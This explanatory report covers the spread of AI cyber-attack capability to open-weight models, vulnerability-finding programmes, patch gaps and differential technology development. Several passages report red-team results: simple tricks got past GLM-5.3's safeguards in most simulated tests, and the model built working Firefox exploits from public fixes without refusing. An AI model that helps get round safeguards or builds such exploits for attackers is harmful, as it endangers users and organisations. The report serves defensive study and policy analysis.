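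AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws and attacking websites, ranging from novice level to work for someone with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. The second was a set of simulated networks that a model has to attack on its own. One of these, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier.

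AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months. Its earlier internal tests, on open-weight models released between January and September 2025, gave an estimate of 6 to 10 months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because there were fewer networks than short tasks, and the networks had no active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

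Other estimates are similar. A Lyptus Research study using 291 tasks found a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of cyber capability and found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

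Part of the difference between the AISI and Epoch figures may come from the date each counts back from. A lag measured to the present grows each day until a better open-weight model appears. AISI compared release dates, whereas Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that Epoch found GLM-5.3 matched the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". If Epoch counted back from mid-October, the lag was closer to five months when GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August.

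It is unclear whether cyber skills spread more slowly than AI capability in general. Epoch AI estimates that the general lag has averaged four months since January 2026, which is shorter than its cyber figure. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a government body that tests models, found the opposite for GLM-5.2, whose cyber skills matched those of a closed model from February and whose overall ability matched that of one from December. The lag also varies a good deal between individual models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon's Ergo on 3 December.

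When progress is fast, a lag of a few months means a larger gap in capability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the frontier can handle tasks a little over half as long as a frontier model can (2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8), and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long (2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8). Defenders who prepare only for what open-weight models can do today will soon be out of date.

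### From Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview with restricted access on 7 April 2026, according to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026). In AISI's tests, that model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since the institute began testing. One might have expected rivals to need longer than usual to match them.

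On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. Only selected security partners had access during that time. Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A little over 20 weeks passed between Anthropic's announcement and the end of August, including the two weeks of Z.ai's hold.

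*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of the new model. GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete software attacks without human help. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the two models as nearly equal at building attacks.

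Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that an open rival is unsafe. Testers without that interest broadly support its view of GLM-5.3's ability, though their results place the model further behind the frontier. Fasano and colleagues report that a CAISI assessment published on 17 September found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security firm Irregular ran it through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but still behind the leading closed ones, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The model's weak safeguards probably matter less than its ability, since users with the weights can often remove even good ones.

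Z.ai's account of how it made the model is more worrying for planners than the test scores. According to the model's documentation, *GLM-5.3*, the company started from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training, the further training that follows the main run. The new version scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting flaws. Because GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, anyone with enough skill and computing power could have attempted the same. This is close to the sudden improvement in already released models that Toner feared. Her other remedy, better forecasting, also did poorly here. Z.ai wrote that cyber capability had developed faster than it expected, even though, Axios reports, it had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks.

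A model that is good at coding is not always equally good at hacking. Kimi K3, which overtook one of Anthropic's models on a coding leaderboard in July, performed well below the newest frontier models in a preliminary cyber evaluation by AISI and CAISI (2026). Forecasters therefore have to estimate the delay for each specific skill.

Some defenders had far less than 20 weeks. On 27 August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, published an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. If Z.ai kept to its two weeks, it released GLM-5.3's weights the next day. A hospital manager who first took the threat seriously on reading the letter would then have had about a day to prepare for GLM-5.3's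 abilities, and the months in the letter could only apply to later capabilities.

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, tested with their cyber safeguards off, have since solved a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mantell and Stewart were already ranking GPT-6 Astra in October, so if the lag stays at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model with similar skill would arrive between about February and May 2027. AISI cautions that its measured lag does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps, so the date could easily be later.

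### What can change in five months

Web browsers can be updated several times in a buffer of this length. Firefox has long released a new version about every four weeks, and most copies update automatically. The remaining risk is within each cycle, when a fix can become public before users receive it. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks.

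Hospital equipment changes much more slowly. A scanner or infusion pump may stay in service for ten years or more. The hospital usually has to wait for the manufacturer to issue an update and then take the machine out of use to install it. If the manufacturer no longer supports the machine, no update will come. In five months, hospitals can find such devices and separate them from the rest of the network, but replacing them takes far longer.

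Vaccine capacity takes even longer to build. In January 2020, scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19, and the first Western regulators authorised vaccines about eleven months later. Supplying most of the world took much longer, and a new vaccine factory normally takes years to build. At the 2020 pace, a five-month warning would be too short even to get a vaccine authorised.

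The 4-to-7-month figure may not apply to biology, since AISI warns against extrapolating from its cyber results to other capabilities. Toner judged in 2025 that the biological buffer had already begun, partly because OpenAI had stated in a safety document that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. If she was right, governments had used up well over a year of that buffer by December 2026. Work on the slowest defences has to begin while the capability is still only forecast, because starting after someone has demonstrated it would be too late.

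### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to create a buffer by announcing a danger while keeping its details secret. They disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so an ordinary software patch cannot remove them. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to make public. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

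The remedy already exists in post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The US standards for it rest on different mathematics that does not share these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to these standards several years from now, but they brought the date forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems to finish earlier. They also wrote that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

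Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery differently. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described new attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them let researchers study them without giving criminals anything to exploit.

Secrecy hampers defenders unusually little in the December case, because an organisation can adopt the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. To fix an ordinary software flaw, a programmer has to know where it is. However, every other laboratory can learn from the announcement that there is something to find. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, which suggests that a third could do so. The companies observed that laboratories outside the United States are also doing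 research. Publishing nothing would have avoided the hint, but most organisations would then have had little reason to hurry.

Outsiders cannot calculate this buffer, because they don't know when the discoveries happened or how hard they are to repeat. If the lag is similar to the one measured for cyber capabilities, open-weight models could reach the same ability at about the time the two companies finish their own migration, or earlier. Even after the migration, if the weaknesses affect encryption, anyone who recorded traffic under the old methods could read it later. Hospitals may take longer to migrate than the two companies, which have large engineering staffs and control most of their own software. A hospital has to wait for its suppliers, and some of its equipment may have the old cryptography built in.

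## Developing protective technologies before dangerous ones

Some defences take longer to build than the time any warning is likely to give, so work on them has to start early. Differential technology development applies the same reasoning to invention, by speeding up protective technologies relative to the dangerous ones they guard against.

### Bostrom's principle

The idea comes from Nick Bostrom, who proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002) slowing the use of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, he wanted research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors to advance while governments delayed biological weapons for as long as possible. He considered a development that helps attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible country gets it first.

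The principle is partly a reply to fatalism. Sandberg's book chapter *Differential Technology Development* discusses Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If that is true, permanent bans will fail, but people can still change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage quoted in the essay *Differential technological development*, that it also matters when a technology is developed, by whom and in what context, and that funding can influence all three.

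Sandberg gives the historical example of vaccines, which could have been developed without ocean-going ships. He writes that if vaccines had come before long sea voyages, they would have prevented the massive pandemics in the New World. This is probably too optimistic, since someone would also have had to vaccinate the people of the Americas before the ships arrived.

### Three kinds of protective technology

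The fullest academic treatment is by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*. Sandberg was one of the five authors, and a journal published a revised version as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). Their own summary, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, distinguishes three kinds of technology that reduce the risk from a dangerous one:

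- A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology. Permissive action links, for example, are locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. An AI model's safeguards also belong here.
- A defensive technology reduces the risk and leaves the dangerous technology as it is. A vaccine protects people from an engineered virus without changing what laboratories can make.
- A substitute technology provides similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does for coal. Some researchers have proposed vaccines for wild animals that spread by themselves as live viruses. A vaccine without a live virus could do the same job more safely.

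The same tool can belong to different classes, depending on which technology it is meant to make safer. Screening DNA orders is a safety technology for DNA synthesis, but a defensive one against an AI model that helps design pathogens. The essay *Beyond defensive technology* mentions an analysis that treats even cyberattack as a substitute for war, because it lets a state pursue political aims less provocatively.

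Early timing matters most for safety technologies. The United States required permissive action links (coded locks) on nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but the armed forces resented them, and installation lagged for years. Sandberg cites a claim that officers may have set the codes to all zeros. He concludes that safety features added late often achieve little. Defensive technologies have an advantage because they don't require cooperation from the people who build the dangerous technology.

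### From a foreseen risk to a decision

Sandbrink and colleagues begin with a specific risk and look for ways to reduce it across a range of technologies. This requires people to foresee or identify what a technology will do and to change when it arrives relative to others. They find that both are sometimes possible. They treat the result as a list of options for a wider review that would also consider costs and fairness.

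Some experiments aim to make a virus spread more easily, so their risk is easy to foresee. A funder can then list possible responses. Sandberg suggests universal vaccines that work against the whole class of viruses, weak points that researchers build into the modified virus, and DNA screening that does more than compare orders with a list of known pathogens. A government could also delay the experiments.

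Sandberg recommends choosing protective technologies that act directly on the problem, produce results people can measure without much dispute, and improve on something that already works. Neglected fields are attractive because early research tends to produce larger gains. Better screening meets these criteria well because suppliers already screen orders and can test a new method on sample sequences. A universal vaccine would be far more valuable, but researchers would have to invent much of it, and the work could take too long or fail. A sensible funder might pay for both but count on only screening being ready within a few years.

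Money can speed up deployment as well as research. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of total shipments, so ten doublings cut the price by almost 90% (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Governments helped make solar panels cheap by buying them before they were competitive. Early orders for air-cleaning equipment could have a similar effect, though its price might not fall as steeply.

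Delaying a dangerous technology is usually harder than speeding up a protective one. Sandberg reviews past bans, from margarine in Canada to nuclear weapons, and finds that they tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority makes the decision. An international ban on blinding laser weapons has held up well since 1998, partly because armies showed little interest in them. Training a frontier AI model takes a large data centre, but AI models otherwise meet these conditions poorly.

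A single developer can also break a delay, while a protective project can start with one willing funder. If ten funders each have a 20% chance of backing a useful protective tool, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does is 89%. This figure slightly overstates the chance of protection, because one funder can pay for an invention but rarely for its use across a country.

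### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain network Ethereum, gave the principle a political purpose in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called his version defensive acceleration, or d/acc, and wrote that the "d" could also stand for decentralised, democratic or differential. He thinks most technology makes life better and that delaying it harms people, but he regards advanced AI as an unusually dangerous exception.

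Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that decentralised, democratic and liberal societies do best when defence is easy. When defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all, and eventually rule by the strongest. He therefore prefers protection that people can use without depending on a central authority. An air filter in a classroom meets that standard. A government database of everyone who orders DNA might stop more attacks, but whoever ran it would gain power over the people in it.

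Sandbrink and colleagues have no such preference and look for whatever reduces the risk. *Thinking Out Loud*, an online commentary, quotes them as writing that coordination through international organisations "may have the greatest leverage" over technologies that affect global power. They also take no position on the overall pace of innovation, which Buterin wants to keep high.

In 2025 Buterin's proposals relied more on central control. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025) reports two proposals for AI safety. One would make the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. The other would build the means for a worldwide "soft pause" into industrial computing hardware, which could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99%. Buterin intended the pause for a critical period of a year or two. His design would authorise all the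 machines or none, so that nobody could use it to favour one company.

Even with that protection, a worldwide pause needs something close to the central authority that d/acc was meant to avoid. This concession seems reasonable, because decentralised defences take time to spread, and if a dangerous capability would otherwise arrive first, only some form of prevention can provide that time. But it also makes d/acc less of an alternative to prevention than its admirers sometimes suggest.

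### Why more effort on both sides can help attackers first

Deciding which technologies to speed up requires knowing whether each one helps attackers or defenders, and the answer can change with how much effort each side makes. The offence-defence balance is how easily attackers succeed against defenders for a given effort on each side. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) expresses the attacker's chance of success as a function of both sides' investment and examines what happens as both invest more.

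Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe built simple models of ground invasions and of attacks through software flaws. In both, extra investment by both sides favours attackers when investment is low and defenders once it is high. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. When few troops guard a long border, an invader can concentrate its forces at an unguarded point. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border, further reinforcements on both sides make a breakthrough harder.

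A simplified version of the software case shows the mechanism, with invented numbers. A program has ten flaws. Any one search team has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw, and the two sides have the same number of teams. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker succeeds by finding at least one that the defender missed. If each side has n teams, and p is the chance that a side finds a given flaw, then

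p = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

chance of a successful attack = 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰

| Teams on each side | Chance that a side finds a given flaw | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 61% |
| 5 | 41% | 94% |
| 20 | 88% | 68% |
| 40 | 98.5% | 14% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 2% |

If the attacker and defender each have one team searching for flaws, the attacker often finds none. If each has five teams, both sides find several flaws, but different ones, so the attacker almost always has one that the defender missed. If each has sixty, the attacker finds nearly every flaw, but the defender has already found and repaired nearly all of them too.

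AI that searches for flaws cheaply works like extra teams for both attackers and defenders. Under the model, such AI could therefore make software less secure for some years and more secure afterwards. Nobody knows where most software is on this curve, but a widely used browser is probably much further along than the control software for a water pump.

The low risk when both sides invest heavily also depends on every user installing the repairs. Suppose a fifth of users never do. As investment grows from one team on each side to sixty, an attacker's chance of success against those users rises from 65% to nearly 100%. With sixty teams on each side, the average chance of success across all users is then about 21%, compared with 2% if everyone installs the repairs. Programmers also keep adding new flaws, so defenders have to keep searching.

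Biology fits the model less well. A program has a limited number of flaws, whereas an attacker can choose among many pathogens or modify one, and most vaccines work against only one or a few. Defenders might never start to gain, however much both sides spend. The main exceptions are measures that block a route many pathogens share, such as indoor air.

### Testing whether a technology is protective

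Whether a technology is worth speeding up depends partly on who can use it, who has to adopt it before it protects anyone, and whether it also helps an attacker.

| Technology | Who can use it | Who has to adopt it | Does it help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that finds software flaws | Anyone who has the tool and the program | Developers, who have to fix the flaws, and users, who have to install the fixes | Yes, until the fixes are installed |
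| Pathogen sequencing, which reads the genetic material in samples such as wastewater | Laboratories with the equipment and staff | Health agencies, which have to sample regularly and act on the results | Slightly, because published genomes add to what an attacker can study |
| Indoor air disinfection | Anyone who runs a building | The owners of many shared buildings | Hardly at all |

Air disinfection is the most clearly protective of the three and the closest to Buterin's ideal, because a school can install it without waiting for anyone else. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* recommends it as part of a move towards pathogen-agnostic tools, which work without advance knowledge of the organism involved. But many buildings would need air disinfection before it could slow an epidemic.

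Whether a tool for finding software flaws is protective depends mostly on who gets it first. If a program's maintainers get it some months before criminals do, they can fix the flaws while few others know of them. Anthropic tried to provide this head start in April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. If everyone gets such a tool at once, it may favour attackers, who need only one flaw and don't have to wait for users to install updates.

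Sequencing a pathogen protects people only if it leads to a response. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) on military biodefence notes that once scientists know a pathogen's genetic sequence, they can design the code for an mRNA vaccine within hours, but that detecting or identifying an attack early is still difficult. Manufacturing and approval take much longer than design, as the COVID-19 vaccines showed. The Centre for Future Generations' *Reinforcing biosecurity* therefore recommends that the European Union invest in sequencing together with rapid vaccine development and measures to suppress transmission.

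A technology can pass all three tests and still move harm elsewhere. *Thinking Out Loud* cites large cars, which protect their occupants at the expense of people in smaller ones, and flood barriers, which can increase erosion nearby. It adds that a country with strong defences might take more risks because it would suffer less from the consequences. In an extreme case, a state that secretly vaccinated its own population against a pathogen would have less to fear from releasing it. Sharing protective technology widely reduces that danger, which is a good argument for Buterin's preference even for people who don't share his politics.

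### Proposals since 2025

Recent proposals apply the principle within AI by choosing which of its uses to speed up. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research organisation Forethought favour tools that improve forecasting and judgement, tools that help rivals negotiate and check agreements, and tools aimed at particular dangers, such as systems that watch for new pathogens. They argue that preparing data, building software around existing models and reserving computing power can make such tools available sooner. A gain of a few months could cover much of the buffer now measured for cyber capabilities.

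The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, published a collection of project proposals called *The Launch Sequence* in 2025. One of them, *The Great Refactor*, would use AI to translate important open-source software into Rust, a programming language that rules out many common memory errors. Translation does better on the third test than a tool that only finds flaws, because it removes a class of flaws from the new version, but the old version remains vulnerable wherever people keep running it.

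Investors have taken an interest too. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, used its interview with Buterin to advertise a def/acc programme for people who want to start companies in this field. However, the number of companies founded is a weak measure of success. Commercial products are only part of what is needed, since few customers will pay for disease surveillance that mainly benefits their neighbours.

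The best evidence that the approach can work comes from cryptography. Sandberg calls the development of quantum-safe encryption a clear example of differential technology development, because researchers foresaw that quantum computers would break most current encryption and began developing replacements before such computers existed. The replacements were therefore ready in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a different threat to the older methods. The case was unusually favourable because researchers had known about the quantum threat since the 1990s.

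### Can anyone predict what a technology will do?

People have often been wrong about what a new technology would do. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no significant military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it to develop a stealth bomber. Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* (2016) describes a related problem called the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to know until many people use it, and by then it is hard to control.

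Sandberg replies that some predictions are much easier than others. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be more destructive than a conventional one, because nuclear reactions release much more energy. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly, as cars did. It is hardest for general-purpose technologies with many indirect effects, such as AI. This is a problem for judging whether AI as a whole is good or bad for security, but much less of a problem for judging a specific tool such as a DNA screening program.

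The dilemma is also a weaker objection to developing protective technologies than to controlling dangerous ones. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an American law review article, recommends considering separately what society knows about a risk and how far it can control it. Society now understands AI-enabled hacking fairly well but controls it poorly, which suits defensive technologies. The working-paper version of *Differential technology development* (2022), by Sandbrink and colleagues, adds that the approach can still help late in a harmful technology's spread. Engineers, for example, kept making cars safer long after most families had one. Forecasts also matter less when a technology would be worth having anyway, as better vaccines would be even if no attack ever came.

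A harder problem is that the argument can be used to justify developing a dangerous technology faster. Sandberg reports a view that safe superintelligent AI could protect against nearly every other global risk, and that society should therefore develop it quickly, if cautiously. He notes that AI safety researchers still dispute this. The view is weakest in assuming that the AI would be safe. If nobody yet knows how to make it safe, the principle implies working on that first.

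### Why invention is not enough

Seat belts show that many people can go without a proven protective technology for decades. *A Half Century of Attempts to Re-Solve Vehicle Occupant Safety*, a paper from a road safety conference, reports that after about forty years of seat belts, only around 60% of people in the United States wore them, compared with close to or above 90% in Canada, Australia and Western Europe. The belts were much the same everywhere, so the difference came from laws, enforcement and habits. American use has since risen to about 90%, partly because of stricter state laws.

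AI cannot speed up the adoption of protective technologies as easily as it speeds up research. An AI model may find a software flaw in an afternoon, but a hospital still has to schedule the repair. Some protective technologies avoid this problem because they require no action from the user, as with airbags and automatic browser updates. Where that is impossible, funding has to cover installation, training and maintenance as well as invention. Governments may also have to require the technology's use, which worked for seat belts, though Buterin would prefer a voluntary scheme.

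## Hardening software and networks

A fix for a software flaw protects only the people who install it. Before they can install it, somebody has to find the flaw, check that it is real, report it to the program's maintainers, and write and release the fix. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the later steps.

### From discovery to installation

Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually report it privately to the maintainers, who may be a company's engineers or a handful of volunteers, before publishing the details. Under the convention Anthropic described in May 2026, the finder publishes after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch appears if the patch comes sooner. The delay gives users time to update before attackers learn what to look for.

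AI models have become very good at finding software flaws. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, their success rate rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The models made a similar jump on a real program, the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws for a single release.

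Mozilla could keep up because its engineers know the code and control the releases. Other companies that repair their own software have also moved quickly. Business customers used Anthropic's scanning tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after it launched.

Volunteers have had a harder time. Several told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic puts the average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview at two weeks, but this can only include patched flaws, so it leaves out the longest delays.

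Releasing the fix starts another race, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. Field Effect's *Critical GitLab vulnerability exploited* describes such a case at GitLab, whose software many companies use to store and manage code. GitLab released a fix on 17 August 2026. Researchers used the public patch to reproduce the flaw within minutes of its disclosure, and attempted attacks followed within days. GitLab updated the copies it hosts, but companies running their own copies had to install the fix themselves, and a company that installs updates once a month could easily have been too late.

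### Early access for defenders

In April 2026, about 50 organisations whose software underpins much of the internet and other infrastructure got access to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Within about a month they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet services company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical.

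*Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme in June. According to Lawfare, the White House reportedly opposed a plan to give 70 more companies access to the model.

Nobody outside the programme can tell how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws have been fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that no public count includes the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own software and quietly patch. Anthropic publishes figures for a separate group of flaws, which its models find in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the early numbers, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

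| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. Many of the reports are recent, so the 12% understates how often flaws eventually get patched. The 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by May are a fairer test. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, 61% of the flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later, well past the usual 90 days. Some of those reports were probably mistaken or duplicates, and Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement, so the true share without a patch could be somewhat lower.

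Findings also queue up before they are reported. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without that check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. It has not yet had the capacity to report some confirmed flaws.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) judges the programme much more harshly and counts only 217 fixes. KIberblick traced the difference to how each side counts. The lower figure covers entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. The higher figure is the better measure of repair, since a patch works just as well if nobody answers the email. (Both sides have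 something to sell: VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and Anthropic sells the models that find them.)

VulnCheck is more persuasive about the burden on maintainers. Volunteers who spend time on false alarms have less time for real flaws. VulnCheck cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and had yet to assess the other nine.

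Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). One reason to do so is that attackers with similar models may find the same flaw while its maintainers are still working on it. But maintainers who could not meet a 90-day deadline are unlikely to meet a 30-day one without more help.

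Daybreak, OpenAI's counterpart to Glasswing, combines the company's models with its programming tool Codex. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion in credits to use it. OpenAI has generally been more open with access than Anthropic, and customers who prove who they are and what they do can use models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI also supplies its most advanced cyber models to security firms that already work inside their customers' systems. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* explains why: "A vulnerability report does not protect an organization." These firms can work out which flaws matter to a customer and help install the fixes. That seems a better use of money than producing more reports for the same volunteers. The size of the credit fund, however, shows only how much help is on offer.

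### The patch gap in Firefox

The patch gap is the time between when a software fix is published and when it reaches users. It is a particular problem for open-source programs, because their developers often publish a fix in the source code before they release the version that contains it. Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, hoping attackers will not notice them.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, tested whether that still works. It imitated an unsophisticated attacker using Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3. For each version of Firefox, the model received the program, a few simple tools and the information public on release day. The model then had up to 48 hours to work unaided.

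GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to get files from their computer. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model never refused, and no provider's safeguards stopped it.

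The $1,000 figure is too low for the first group to try this. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, which is about $17,000 for each of the six versions. A group that already had a working method would pay roughly $1,000, and an organised criminal group could afford it either way.

Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed after about another $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Still, the result shows that two browsers with similar purposes can differ considerably in how hard they are to attack. Even in Firefox, the published fixes were not enough to attack the most recent versions. The model also needed a flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla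 repaired that flaw in the next release on 27 October, which should make later attacks of this kind harder.

The obvious response is to release faster, and both browsers now ship updates every week. A simple model gives an idea of the benefit. Suppose a fix becomes public at a random moment between two releases and ships in the next one. If releases are T days apart and an attack takes a days to build, then

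average exposure before release = (T − a)² ÷ 2T

If attackers need two days to build an attack, a four-week release cycle leaves users exposed for about 12 days on average, and a weekly cycle for just under 2 days. If attackers need only half a day, the weekly figure rises to 3 days. These figures exclude the time users take to install the release and the added wait when a fix goes through a test version first.

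Developers can also keep a fix private until it is ready to ship, as Ament and colleagues recommend. This closes most of the gap before release but not the gap between release and installation. AI is getting better at turning a finished program back into readable code, so attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw that was fixed, even if the developer never publishes the code. Anthropic has demonstrated this on Windows with a Mythos model. For people who install updates late, keeping a fix private therefore offers little more protection than publishing it.

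### Protection that does not depend on the flaw

Some measures limit what an attacker can do whichever flaw they use, even if no patch exists. Anthropic's May update recommends basic controls from US and British government bodies for this reason. Such measures matter more as the number of known, unpatched flaws grows.

Memory-safe programming languages such as Rust prevent most memory errors. In older languages such as C, the programmer has to keep track of which parts of memory each piece of data may use. A mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite data that should be out of reach. About two thirds of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard that have an entry in the public CVE catalogue are memory errors. That share is probably higher than in software generally, because many of the programs on the list are written in C or related languages.

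Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, as its engineers wrote more of the new code in memory-safe languages. They did not have to rewrite all the old code, because recently written code tends to contain the most flaws. No language prevents every mistake, though. The dashboard also lists a critical flaw in the chat program Rocket.Chat that let an attacker skip the login and gain an administrator's powers, and a programmer could make the same kind of error in Rust.

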